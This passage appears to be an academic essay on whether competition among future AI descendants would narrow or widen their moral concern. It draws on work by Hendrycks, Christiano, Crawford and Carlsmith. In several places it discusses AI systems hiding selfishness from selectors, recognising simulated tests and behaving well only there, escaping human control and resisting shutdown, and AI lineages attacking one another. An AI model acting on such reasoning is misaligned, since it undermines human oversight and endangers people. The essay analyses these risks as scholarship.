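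A serious weakness of these studies is that researchers can't assign violence at random. Attackers may have targeted community leaders, who were probably more cooperative to begin with. Most of the studies control for such differences where the data allow, and different methods give fairly similar results. Bauer and colleagues also found that victims of ordinary crime became more cooperative by about as much as victims of war, which counts against the idea that conflict between groups causes the change. People who have lost their savings or feel unsafe might simply need their neighbours more.

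An experiment in Papua New Guinea, which Choi and Bowles discuss, found clearer hostility to outsiders. One person divided money with another while an observer watched and could pay to punish an ungenerous divider. Dividers gave more to members of their own language group. When a member of the observer's group received an unfair share, the observer punished the divider more severely if he was an outsider.

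### The threat thesis

If war can strengthen loyalty to one's own side, peace might allow concern to spread beyond it. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell argue that humans evolved to adjust how far their concern extends according to how dangerous other groups seem. They compare this to water fleas, which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemicals from predators while developing. Armour slows a flea down, so it is worth growing only when predators are around. Hostility to strangers likewise protects a group in dangerous times but deprives it of trade, marriages and allies in safe ones. Buchanan and Powell think this response varies by degree rather than simply being on or off.

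Their account implies that inclusive morality is a luxury that becomes widespread and stable only once people have escaped conditions such as violence, disease and scarcity. It would recede if those conditions returned, or if people merely believed they had, so some leaders have a reason to spread that belief. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, adds that tribal thinking presents political disputes as emergencies in which ordinary moral limits don't apply.

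Their third claim is that mistaken fear can create a real danger. If one group wrongly thinks another is hostile, it may take precautions that the other group mistakes for preparations to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis described such spirals in the Cold War. Evolution may have made people more likely to see hostility where there is none, because our ancestors risked their lives by trusting a dangerous stranger but lost only a trading partner by avoiding a harmless one.

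Several kinds of evidence fit the thesis. Favouritism towards one's own group is stronger in countries with more infectious disease, though these countries also tend to be poorer and have weaker governments, so disease may not be the cause. In the ultimatum game, people from societies with well-developed markets offer strangers fairer shares than people from societies without them. Chimpanzees, whose food is scarce and scattered, often kill members of neighbouring groups, while bonobos, whose food is plentiful, live fairly peacefully alongside their neighbours.

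Buchanan and Powell argue that safety allows inclusion but doesn't produce it on its own. Without incentives and moral argument, people may treat outsiders politely for selfish reasons, cooperating with them without caring about them. They also think favouritism towards insiders varies less with circumstances than hostility to outsiders does.

The studies of war survivors support only part of the thesis. Violence increased kindness to insiders, as Buchanan and Powell would expect, but it didn't reduce kindness to outsiders. However, the outsiders in the Sierra Leone game came from a distant village, not an enemy group, and neither ethnicity nor religion was central to that war. A better test would compare how people treat the group that attacked them and uninvolved strangers.

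### Objections to the threat thesis

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, objects that if inclusive morality needs peace and prosperity, it will be missing where it is needed most, such as in a country where ethnic groups are killing each other. Sauer would rely on institutions that protect outsiders whether or not anyone cares about them. For example, a judge who dislikes foreigners can still enforce a contract in a foreigner's favour.

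This is probably the best advice for a society already in trouble, but institutions also give way under threat. In 1942 the United States government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, most of them American citizens, and two years later the Supreme Court upheld the policy of removing them from their homes. The dispute therefore depends on whether laws or feelings last longer in a frightened society. Institutions may have an advantage among AI descendants, since programs could enforce some rules automatically, with no frightened officials to suspend them.

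Faria and colleagues, who defend favouritism towards one's own group as a virtue, raise a different objection to Buchanan and Powell's view that people with plenty of resources no longer need their morality to help them reproduce. They argue that what matters in the long run is how many children a group has compared with its rivals. Suppose a universalist group averages 2.5 children per couple and an equally large tribal group averages 3. Both are growing and neither is short of food, but after ten generations the tribal group is about six times as large.

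The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if children keep their parents' values and tribalism itself leads groups to have more children. As evidence that it does, the paper notes that poorer, more tribal countries have higher birth rates. But those countries also have less schooling and higher child mortality, and their birth rates have been falling as they grow richer. The objection is stronger for AI descendants, because their copies can keep their values exactly and their numbers depend directly on the resources they keep for themselves.

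Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that liberal values spread partly because many people adopt them out of self-interest, and partly because richer societies suppress violence and make it easier to empathise. The second reason agrees with Buchanan and Powell's account, but the first differs from it and can't easily explain concern for animals, since people gain nothing by sparing them.

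### Threats between AI descendants

Buchanan and Powell's thesis concerns human psychology, and AI descendants might have no such dial. But they could still have good reasons to attack each other. Suppose two groups each own hardware worth 10 and would gain 2 each from peaceful trade. If one attacks while the other waits, the attacker captures the other's hardware with probability p and otherwise loses its own. If both attack at once, the odds are even. Let s be the chance that the other side attacks. Attacking then pays better than waiting when

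s > 6 − 10p.

If striking first gives no advantage, p is 0.5 and no amount of fear makes attacking worthwhile. At p = 0.55, a group should attack if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. At p = 0.59, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. Above 0.6, attacking is worthwhile even against a rival that is certain to be peaceful. A small shift in favour of the attacker can therefore turn trading partners into enemies without changing what either of them values. An agent that valued captured hardware for its own sake would attack even more readily.

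It is unclear whether p would be high or low for AI descendants. A defender has to fix every flaw in its system, because an attacker needs to find only one. But a defender could have capable agents search its own code first, and keeping backups in many places would make the defender hard to destroy. Backups would also reduce what an attacker achieves by winning. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, parochial altruists became more common when defeat was deadlier. A winner that could wipe a captured data centre and fill it with its own copies would inflict a very deadly defeat.

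How quickly rivals can arm also affects how much they fear each other. In 1914 Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia had finished mobilising, so Russian mobilisation gave Germany a reason to attack immediately. Software can copy itself in minutes, but a new chip factory takes years to build. If two groups already used all their hardware for fighting, their relative strength could change only slowly, and each could watch the other's factories. If most of their hardware was doing ordinary work, either side could switch it to attacking overnight. Two equally strong groups would then have little assurance of still being equal the next day, and in Choi and Bowles's model a sudden gap in strength starts wars.

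Inspection could reduce these fears. If p is 0.55 and an inspection lowers s from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, both sides do better by trading. But at p = 0.8, a group that discovers its rival is peaceful does better by attacking it. The two groups would then need to bind themselves, for instance by running programs that attack only if the other side's program would. Each would get 2 from trade, compared with an average of 0 if they attacked each other.

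Even then, either side could be hiding copies that run a different program, and this would be almost impossible to rule out because a model's weights fit on a hard drive. Large data centres are much easier to find because they use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could therefore limit how many copies a rival could run at once, much as American and Soviet satellites counted missile silos without revealing anyone's intentions.

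While people can still do serious damage, AI descendants might see them as the only threat whose intentions they couldn't verify, because nobody can inspect a human mind. Once people become harmless, AI descendants would have no reason to fear them, but also no military reason to want them as allies.

Selection might even give AI descendants the adjustable response to outsiders that Buchanan and Powell describe, since agents that were open in safe times and hostile in dangerous ones would do better than agents that were always open or always hostile. Such agents would treat outsiders well in any test they didn't perceive as dangerous. Testers would have to simulate a credible attack to see whether the agents would turn hostile, and an agent that recognised the simulation might stay friendly.

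## What buyers reward and what concern costs: selection in markets

So far, AI systems have spread through sales rather than conquest. Whom AI descendants come to care about will depend partly on who chooses between them and how much competition those choosers face.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish AIs even if nobody wants them. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the two agents behave identically most of the time, but the second can also break the law when doing so is safe and profitable. The second agent earns a little more, and other companies copy it. Hendrycks expects supervision to weaken in a similar way. Employees check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a mistake the checking looks like a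 waste of money, and companies that keep paying for it fall behind.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. A program that takes over someone's job counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a person. So does an AI that is generous to other AIs but not to people.

He then asks whether the mechanisms that made humans altruistic would make AIs altruistic towards humans, and doubts it in each case. Reciprocity protects people only while they have something to offer, just as humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Kinship would lead AIs to favour other AIs. Humans are much more closely related to cows than to any program, and few people would want an AI to treat them as humans treat cows. Competition between groups would favour all-AI groups, unless people add something to a mixed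 group.

Moral reasoning could still protect people, but Hendrycks thinks it would do so only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI maximizing total pleasure might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy. He adds that when people imagine designing a fair society without knowing their position in it, they rarely consider that they might be an animal, such as a cow.

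The argument from kinship is weaker than it seems. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness matters because helping a relative spreads the helper's own trait. People carry none of an AI's code, but they decide which code to copy. If someone gets good help from an AI and orders a thousand more copies, that help spreads the AI's code much as helping a relative with many offspring would.

### The domestication reply

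In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they object to Hendrycks's prediction that these systems will be selfish. They argue that we should expect selfishness only from blind selection. In directed selection, the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Bred dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as much as wolves do, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill or stop breeding from dogs that attack them.

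Hendrycks anticipated this in an appendix. He argues that the people who seem to be choosing have little freedom, because competition requires companies to pick the most competitive model. On that view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich reply that two industries became safer under competition. Airlines advertise their safety records because passengers avoid dangerous ones, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit produced, though critics once predicted that rival suppliers would cut corners. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate than either, since it has far more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works. But they point out that breeders worked without understanding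 genes for most of history, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

These examples support a narrower conclusion than the one Boudry and Friederich draw. Selection by customers protects customers, but anyone else depends on rules or on customers who care about them. Airline passengers would die in a crash, so they have a reason to pay for safety. People who buy electricity don't usually live beside the reactor, and regulators did much to make reactors safe.

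Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". A military could breed AIs to be as lethal as possible and still control which ones it copies. Some people have bred dogs to be vicious to everyone except their owner.

### Hidden traits and escaped lineages

A clever AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would try, but reply that the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their reply is fair if "selfish" means valuing one's own survival for its own sake. But selection can favour a false appearance even if no agent plans one. Hendrycks notes that an AI may spread because it seems useful, and that trainers who reward answers they believe to be true will sometimes reward false answers that match their own mistakes. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that a breeder "can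 act only on external and visible characters". A customer can see whether an AI wrote a good report, but usually not whether it bullied a supplier's staff to get the figures.

The survival drive also matters less for the moral circle than the dispute suggests, because an obedient AI that doesn't mind being switched off can still disregard everyone except its owner.

Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated only while people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are half-domesticated at best, since most choose their own mates. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger. Open competition over many generations would favour AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

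They doubt that selection would stay blind even then, because very intelligent AIs would probably plan their own evolution. Such planning works if a single AI controls everything, or if all the planners agree. Otherwise, however carefully each lineage plans, selection will act on the differences between their plans, and a lineage that plans to keep caring about outsiders can still lose ground to one that plans only to grow.

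### Whose interests a buyer selects for

Under directed selection, AI descendants would inherit some of their buyers' concern for others. Suppose a lender is choosing between two AI systems that collect debts. One recovers 65 of every 100 owed. The other recovers 60, because it stops when a debtor can no longer afford food. Only the lender pays for the system, so the lender will choose the second one only if they think the debtors' meals are worth losing 5 of every 100 owed.

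The number of such buyers depends partly on whether they face competition themselves. A family whose home assistant refuses to lie to the neighbours may be slightly worse off, but it won't be replaced by a more ruthless family. A lender that recovers 5 less per 100 than its rivals may have to charge higher interest and lose borrowers. Households can therefore choose AIs that reflect whatever concern they have, while companies in highly competitive markets face the same kind of selection as the AIs they buy.

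Buyers can also be worse than indifferent when they want a service that harms someone else. In some places, private garages test whether a car's exhaust is clean enough for the road. The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012) quotes research finding that garages seem to cheat more on these tests when they risk losing customers to rivals. Drivers want to pass and garages want their repeat business, but the people who breathe the exhaust aren't the garages' customers.

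Basu's *When Competition Corrupts* describes a model with a similar result. Some firms pay a bribe to avoid installing legally required environmental safeguards, which lowers their costs. Once the market becomes competitive enough, the honest firms go out of business.

Liability can change what a buyer wants. If a court makes a lender pay for a debtor's hospital treatment, the lender has a reason to buy a collection system that stops before the debtor has to go without food. But someone has to bring the case, and a being that can't sue needs someone to sue on its behalf.

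### What concern costs over many generations

Suppose two lineages of AI descendants start out equal, and one of them protects outsiders who give nothing in return. This leaves it less to invest in new copies, so it grows 2% less per generation than the other. After n generations its share of the population is

0.98ⁿ / (1 + 0.98ⁿ).

The share falls from 50% to about 12% after 100 generations and to under 2% after 200. Neither lineage has changed its values or attacked the other.

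How soon this would matter depends on the length of a generation. If companies replace their models every four months, 200 generations take about 67 years, and people would have time to notice and intervene. They would have far less time if the software copied itself once a day.

How much concern slows growth matters just as much. If it slows growth by 0.2% per generation, the concerned share takes about 1,000 generations to fall to 12%, and at 0.02% it takes about 10,000. Protecting eight billion people might use a tiny part of a vast AI economy, so concern for them could last a long time. Protecting every being that can suffer, including new artificial ones, could use far more.

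The caring lineage can also lose share while it grows. If the indifferent lineage grows by 10% per generation, the caring one grows by about 7.8%, and after 100 generations it is roughly 1,800 times its original size. The outsiders it protects might be safe. They are at risk when both lineages need the same land or electricity, because the indifferent one, by then more than seven times as large, can outbid the caring one.

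### What could cancel the loss

Concern could make up for the growth it sacrifices if others prefer to deal with agents that show it. Suppose some partners value the caring lineage's record and offer it 10% better terms. If a fifth of its partners do this, the lineage gains 2% and keeps its share of the population. If only a tenth do, it still grows about 1% more slowly than its rival and has about 27% of the population left after 100 generations. This favours generosity that partners can see.

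Slack also protects concern for outsiders. An agent has slack when it has resources left over after spending what it needs to keep its share of the population. Suppose chip factories can supply each lineage with only 1,000 chips a month, while each earns enough to buy 1,100. The spare money can't buy growth, so a lineage that spends it on outsiders grows just as fast. Slack disappears when somebody finds a way to turn the spare money into growth, for instance by building more factories. An agent might instead postpone its generosity until the competition is over. This is the idea behind the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with any long-term values can copy the most competitive strategy and so lose nothing by holding those values.

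A rule that makes every lineage spend the same 2% of its resources on outsiders removes the disadvantage, because all of them grow more slowly and their shares stay equal. The rule needs enforcement, since an agent that evades it gains 2%. If inspectors catch one evader in ten each generation, the fine has to take at least a fifth of the evader's resources to make evasion unprofitable. The rule also has to cover every competitor, because a lineage outside it would grow faster than those inside it.

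### Prejudice and ethics as luxuries

Economists have studied the same problem in firms rather than lineages. Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that people lose money by acting on their prejudice. Suppose a worker from either of two groups produces goods worth 100 a day. Because most employers refuse to hire from one group, its members work for 80, while members of the favoured group get 90. A firm that hires only the favoured group makes 10 per worker, while an unprejudiced firm that hires from the excluded group makes 20. If the unprejudiced firm cuts its prices by 12% and the other matches them, the first still makes 8 per worker and the second loses 2. As more firms hire from the excluded group, its wages rise.

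There is some evidence for this. Several decades ago American states began to lift rules that protected banks from competition. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan reported in 2001 that after deregulation men's wages in banking fell by about 12 per cent and women's by only about 3 per cent, and that women's share of management jobs rose. Banks had apparently been sharing the profits from this protection mostly with men.

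Becker recognised that his argument has a limit. If customers are the prejudiced ones, a firm that hires from the excluded group loses sales, and competition puts it at a disadvantage for being fair.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, applies closely related reasoning to good conduct. He assumes that owners value behaving ethically but treat it as a normal good, something people buy more of as they get richer. Suppose a factory that employs adults makes a pair of shoes for 8 and sells it for 10, while a rival that employs children makes a pair for 6. If competition pushes the price down to 9, the first owner's profit per pair halves, and he may begin to doubt that he can afford to keep employing adults. At 7 he loses money on every pair, and the factory will close if he still refuses to employ children.

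Shleifer finds the same pattern in corruption, executive pay, misleading accounts and the commercial activities of universities. His account of corruption is the most relevant to third parties. When an official demands a bribe for a permit a firm is entitled to anyway, the firm's costs rise and it has a reason to complain. When the official takes a bribe to overlook unpaid taxes, the firm's costs fall, both sides gain, and neither reports it. This second kind of bribery spreads through competitive markets because the public, the only loser, isn't party to the deal.

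Becker argues that competition reduces discrimination by employers, and Shleifer argues that it encourages child labour. Both rely on the same mechanism. Owners give up profit to act on their preferences, cruel or kind, and competition removes the profit that lets them do so. Workers excluded by prejudice therefore gain if they have labour to sell, while children lose because owners can no longer afford to refuse their cheap labour. So competition tends to widen cooperation to include everyone who is useful, while narrowing concern to whatever costs nothing.

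### Shleifer's long-run reply

Shleifer is nonetheless optimistic, because competition also creates wealth, and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour, both through their governments and in what people buy. Citing the economist Benjamin Friedman, he adds that people's moral views become more inclusive as they grow richer. He doesn't think consumers will fix the problem unprompted, because most want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. He is nearly as doubtful about moral persuasion, which works on a firm like Nike that earns extra profits from its name but not on one that barely survives. Regulation often fails where enforcement is weak.

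Child labour has often followed this pattern. In Vietnam it fell by more than a quarter between 1993 and 1998, while the economy was growing fast. The economist Eric Edmonds attributed most of the fall among families that escaped poverty to their higher spending. Those parents presumably already cared about their children, and higher incomes let them act on that concern. The fall in child labour is therefore weaker evidence that wealth creates concern for strangers.

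Shleifer's long-run reply also depends on rising income per head. Growth has raised income per head in human societies because birth rates fell as people got richer. AI descendants that copy themselves whenever they can afford to would spend each gain on more copies, until the average copy earned barely enough to keep running. The economy could grow a thousandfold without leaving any copy with income to spare. Shleifer's optimism would then hold only if something limited copying, and open competition works against such limits.

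### Whether markets change people

Selection works by changing which agents survive. Markets might also change the agents themselves, and a series of experiments has tested this on people.

In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered German students 10 euros to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus and would otherwise have been gassed, and the experimenters cared for those the students saved. When students decided alone, about 46 per cent took the money. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they made a deal. About 72 per cent of these sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

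Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, reproduced the main result but found that repeated play, rather than the market, eroded moral behaviour. In Falk and Szech's experiment, the students who decided alone did so once, whereas the traders played ten rounds and the analysis used each trader's lowest price over all ten. Bartling and colleagues therefore ran versions with and without a market, each with either one round or ten. Their participants chose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a donation of 60 francs, enough for a leprosy patient's operation in India. In a separate group, 61 of 62 people expected others to judge taking the money socially unacceptable.

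This leaves Falk and Szech's claim unsupported, but it isn't entirely reassuring. Companies and AI systems make the same sort of decision thousands of times, so an effect of repetition could matter more outside the laboratory than an effect of markets would.

For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs. On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who faced competition would behave worse than one who didn't about 52 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference. The half of the designs that other teams had rated as better showed no clear effect.

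The effect also varied across designs by more than chance can explain. The standard deviation of the true effect was about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. Assuming a bell curve again, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence on this question, whichever direction its result points.

Research outside the laboratory suggests the opposite. The evidence that people in market societies offer strangers fairer shares includes experiments that Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2010, covering 15 populations from foragers to American wage earners. They measured exposure to markets by the share of food people bought instead of growing or hunting it. Benjamin Enke (2023) studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies and found that stories gave more prominence to trust, kindness and moral values that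 apply to everyone where communities had traded with one another and used money.

Neither study proves that markets made people kinder. Fair-minded societies may find it easier to trade, though Enke compared neighbouring societies, looked at distance from old trade routes, and found suggestive evidence that trade came first. Folk tales also record the values a society professes, which may differ from how it behaves. And the strangers in these studies are people, any of whom might become a trading partner, so a society could learn to treat them all fairly without considering animals.

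None of this research tests selection directly. Huber's participants were paid for a short online experiment, and nobody in it went bankrupt for being honest. In Shleifer's model, that kind of bankruptcy is the mechanism. Competition could have a small effect on how people behave and still have a large effect on which firms remain after twenty years.

### Beings with nothing to sell

Farm animals are the hardest test for the idea that markets widen concern. They can't sell their labour, sue, or take their business elsewhere, so their treatment depends on how much buyers care about them and how much it costs to treat them well.

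People have directed the breeding of chickens more closely than they are ever likely to direct the evolution of AI. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised three strains on the same feed, two that breeders had left unselected since 1957 and 1978, and a commercial one from 2005. At eight weeks the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds about 4.2. Breeders produced the meat that shoppers paid for, but the birds' legs suffered. In a 2008 study of 51,000 chickens on British farms, Toby Knowles and colleagues found that more than a quarter walked badly at about 40 days old, and 3 per cent could hardly walk at all. People now slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, so the lineage has been an evolutionary success, but as Hendrycks says of evolution generally, maximizing fitness does not maximize wellbeing.

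Wealth has had mixed effects on the treatment of farm animals, rather than the clear improvement Shleifer would hope for. Rich countries pioneered factory farming, and their people eat far more meat than people in poor countries. Rich countries have also passed most of the laws against the harshest cages. Both facts fit his model, since richer people spend more on both meat and the ethical treatment of animals.

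Buyers pay for animal welfare when it is cheap and clearly labelled. More than half of British eggs now come from free-range hens, but only a few per cent of Britain's meat chickens live free-range, where the price difference is much larger. Persuasion has worked on the kind of company Shleifer expected, one with a famous name to protect, unlike a farmer who sells unlabelled eggs to a wholesaler. In 2015 McDonald's promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens for its American restaurants within ten years, and it finished early, in 2024.

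People have voted for more animal protection than they buy. In 2018 about 63 per cent of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, when most eggs sold in the United States still came from caged hens. Some voters must have been buying the eggs they voted to ban. This need not be hypocrisy, because one shopper paying extra for better eggs has almost no effect, while a law changes the whole market by making everybody pay.

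The law also has to cover competitors. Britain banned sow stalls, crates in which a pregnant pig can't turn round, in 1999, but kept importing pork from countries that allowed them. Its pig herd shrank by roughly 40 per cent over the next decade. A strong pound and outbreaks of disease contributed, so the ban's share of the decline is uncertain. California avoided this problem by banning the sale of such pork, wherever it was produced, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 2023.

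A farm company buying an AI system to run its barns today will choose the one that produces cheap meat within the law and keeps the hens as the owner wants. Such an AI would be thoroughly domesticated, and customers would have no complaint.

AI descendants would have little reason to farm people who had nothing left to sell, so Hendrycks's comparison with gorillas fits such people better than the comparison with hens. Hardly anyone wants to harm gorillas, but people want their land. Mountain gorillas now number more than 1,000 and are doing better than most gorillas, partly because they bring in tourist money. Visitors to Rwanda pay 1,500 dollars each to spend an hour near them.

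## Agents that compete now and act on their values later

Concern for outsiders slows a lineage's growth only if the lineage acts on it while its rivals are still growing. It could instead compete exactly as an indifferent lineage does, and help others once it holds resources that nobody can take away. Paul Christiano based an optimistic argument on this possibility in a 2013 essay, *Why might the future be good?*

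### Why planners with different values behave alike

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first won't get far if it starts creating happy people straight away and lets the second take every star. To influence the distant future, both must survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking over. They do the same things while they compete, so selection can't favour one agent's values over the other's.

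Christiano gave two reasons why animals don't behave like this. First, they don't plan backwards from distant goals. A fox feeds her cubs because she has an urge to, not because she wants foxes to exist in a thousand years, so selection had to build in the urge. Second, values pass poorly from one generation to the next. Parents can't choose their children's values, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff, whose own values gradually replace its founder's.

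AI descendants might escape both limits, since they could plan centuries ahead and build successors that share their goals. Christiano thought selection would then favour patience. Suppose two lineages each earn 5 per cent a year on what they own. One reinvests everything, while the other spends two fifths of its earnings on itself. After a century the patient lineage is about seven times as rich, and after five centuries about 15,000 times as rich. Preferences about what happens to oneself would eventually lose influence to preferences about the distant future.

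Christiano guessed that people's preferences for the distant future resemble the moral views they profess, and that reflection would bring them closer together. He expected a bargain among those preferences to produce a future perhaps ten times worse than one built on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

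### What patience does to moral circles

If Christiano is right, selection removes one kind of narrowness, caring only about oneself and the near future. But someone who wants her nation, religion or family line to own the galaxies can be just as patient as someone who wants to protect every being that can suffer.

Suppose agents who care only about the near term start with 90 per cent of all influence. The rest belongs to agents who want a good future for humans only (5 per cent), agents who care about all sentient beings (3 per cent) and agents loyal to their own lineage (2 per cent). Once selection has removed the short-term agents, these three groups hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The group that cares about all sentient beings has ten times its original share, but so do the other two. No agent has come to care about anyone new, so the width of the moral circle depends on who was patient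 at the start.

Bargains among the survivors could still change how they treat others. Suppose the lineage-loyal agents run their factories with artificial minds that suffer, and switching to minds that don't would reduce their output by 1 per cent. They don't care which they use, so agents who care about all sentient beings could pay them slightly more than the lost output to switch. This protects beings the factory owners care nothing about, as long as somebody with influence cares about them. However, the owners could threaten to create more suffering minds unless they are paid not to. That threat works only on agents who care about those minds, so a wide moral circle can be a weakness in bargaining.

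An agent that waits to act on its values does little for beings who need help now. A lineage that postpones all its concern treats pigs the same way an indifferent lineage would, perhaps for thousands of years.

### Crawford's model

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examined Christiano's conclusion with the replicator equation, a standard model of how groups gain and lose share under selection:

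dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, through children or converts, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows as long as it spreads faster than average.

In the simplest case, 1 per cent of people care about the far future and broadly share Christiano's values, and everyone else cares only about the near term. If the first group spreads at a rate of 1.1 and the second at 1, the first eventually makes up almost the whole population. Under Crawford's equation it reaches 5 per cent after about 16.5 steps, although he writes that this happens within 7. The ratio between the groups has to rise from 1:99 to 5:95, a factor of 5.2, and it grows by a factor of e^0.1 per step, so this takes ln(5.2)/0.1 steps. After 7 steps the share is only 2 per cent. If each step is a decade, reaching 5 per cent takes about 165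 years rather than 70. His figures for a rate of 1.5, roughly 10 per cent after 5 steps and 60 per cent after 10, do fit the equation.

The outcome changes when Crawford adds fanatics, who also care about the far future but want it to serve a single creed, nation or ethnic group. In his example the impartial group spreads at 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and the short-term majority at 1. Solving the equation gives these shares:

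| Step | Impartial | Fanatical | Short-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% |

The fanatics overtake the impartial group at about step 5.4. The impartial share peaks at step 8.4, when the population's average rate reaches 1.5, and by step 20 it has fallen almost to its starting level. The impartial group never shrinks in absolute numbers, and it always spreads faster than the short-term majority. It loses share only because the fanatics, who are also patient, spread faster.

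Crawford grants that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently, and gives an example in which fanatics lose. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5 per cent each and the impartial group with 5 per cent. The fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8, and the impartial group spreads steadily at 1.5. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the impartial one, but each fanatical group averages only 0.92. After each fanatical group has had one turn, the impartial share is about 95 per cent.

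The outcome therefore depends on whose growth lasts. Impartial values may naturally appeal to more people, but Crawford points out that fanatical movements have spread quickly in times of fear and upheaval, as Nazism did in the 1930s. This fits Buchanan and Powell's view that people's moral concern narrows when they feel threatened. Fanatics may also have influence out of proportion to their numbers because they are readier to seize power and silence dissent, though impartial people may be better at compromise and at understanding the world.

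Crawford also doubts that patient people will outdo impatient ones. Someone who cares about billions of future lives has good reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because a mistake could do so much harm and because she may be wrong about what is valuable. A politician who thinks only about his own career can change the distant future without hesitating or even intending to.

The model has an important limitation as a reply to Christiano, because each group in it spreads at a fixed rate, while Christiano's planners can adopt whatever methods work. If the impartial group had spread at 1.8 from the beginning, it would have kept its five-to-one lead over the fanatics and ended with 83 per cent of the population. If it had switched to the faster methods only at step 8.4, it would have preserved only its size relative to the fanatics at that point and ended with 29 per cent.

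### The strategy-stealing assumption

In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the strategy himself, since an extra mark never hurts. Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applied the idea to AI systems that have different goals from ours and seek influence over the long-run future. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning power they can later use however they like. If it holds, a group that starts with a tenth of the world's resources would end with about a tenth of the influence.

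In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, a computer scientist, suggested treating this as a goal rather than an assumption, because people would have to do a lot of work to make it true. He also argued that people give the distant future less weight than they would if they thought about it more, which gives an advantage to AI systems that already care about it. Christiano had called this a one-time advantage, but Dai answered that even that could cause much of the universe's potential value to be lost. Christiano shared this worry and added that people might give their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

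Dai's most serious objection was that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI that defers to its owner will repeat its owner's mistakes, while a rival that serves only its own goals won't. Christiano replied that the AI would follow a broad wish rather than narrow instructions such as starting a car company. It would use everything it knew to decide how to gain influence for its owner, and would leave the owner in control of that influence. This seems a reasonable answer for owners willing to delegate that much, but owners who insist on approving each move would still fall behind.

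### When copying fails

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition, even if engineers could make AI systems pursue exactly the values people choose. He thought the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways.

His main example is power-maximizing values, which prize growth and control of resources for their own sake. An agent that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips needs resources for later, so it wouldn't burn an entire galaxy just to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A power maximizer would, because it has no other use for the galaxy. An impartial agent could copy the paperclip maker's strategy without losing anything, but copying the power maximizer's would destroy the resources it was competing for.

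Moral constraints also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival that does both, and lying damages the rival's reputation only if someone detects it. The most competitive strategy might also cause harm directly, for instance by relying on workers who suffer. An agent that objects to suffering then either falls behind or causes the suffering it meant to prevent.

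Agents that protect the vulnerable have weaknesses that others don't. Humans need breathable air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. If two AI lineages are at war and only one protects people, the other can release an engineered virus without risking anything of its own. The protector could copy the virus but would gain nothing by using it.

Carlsmith mentions several subtler disadvantages. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. Agents that don't stop to reflect may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. Agents that don't care what their successors value can skip checking those values. This matters when each generation of AI designs a more capable one, because a new design is harder to compare with its predecessor than a copy is with its original.

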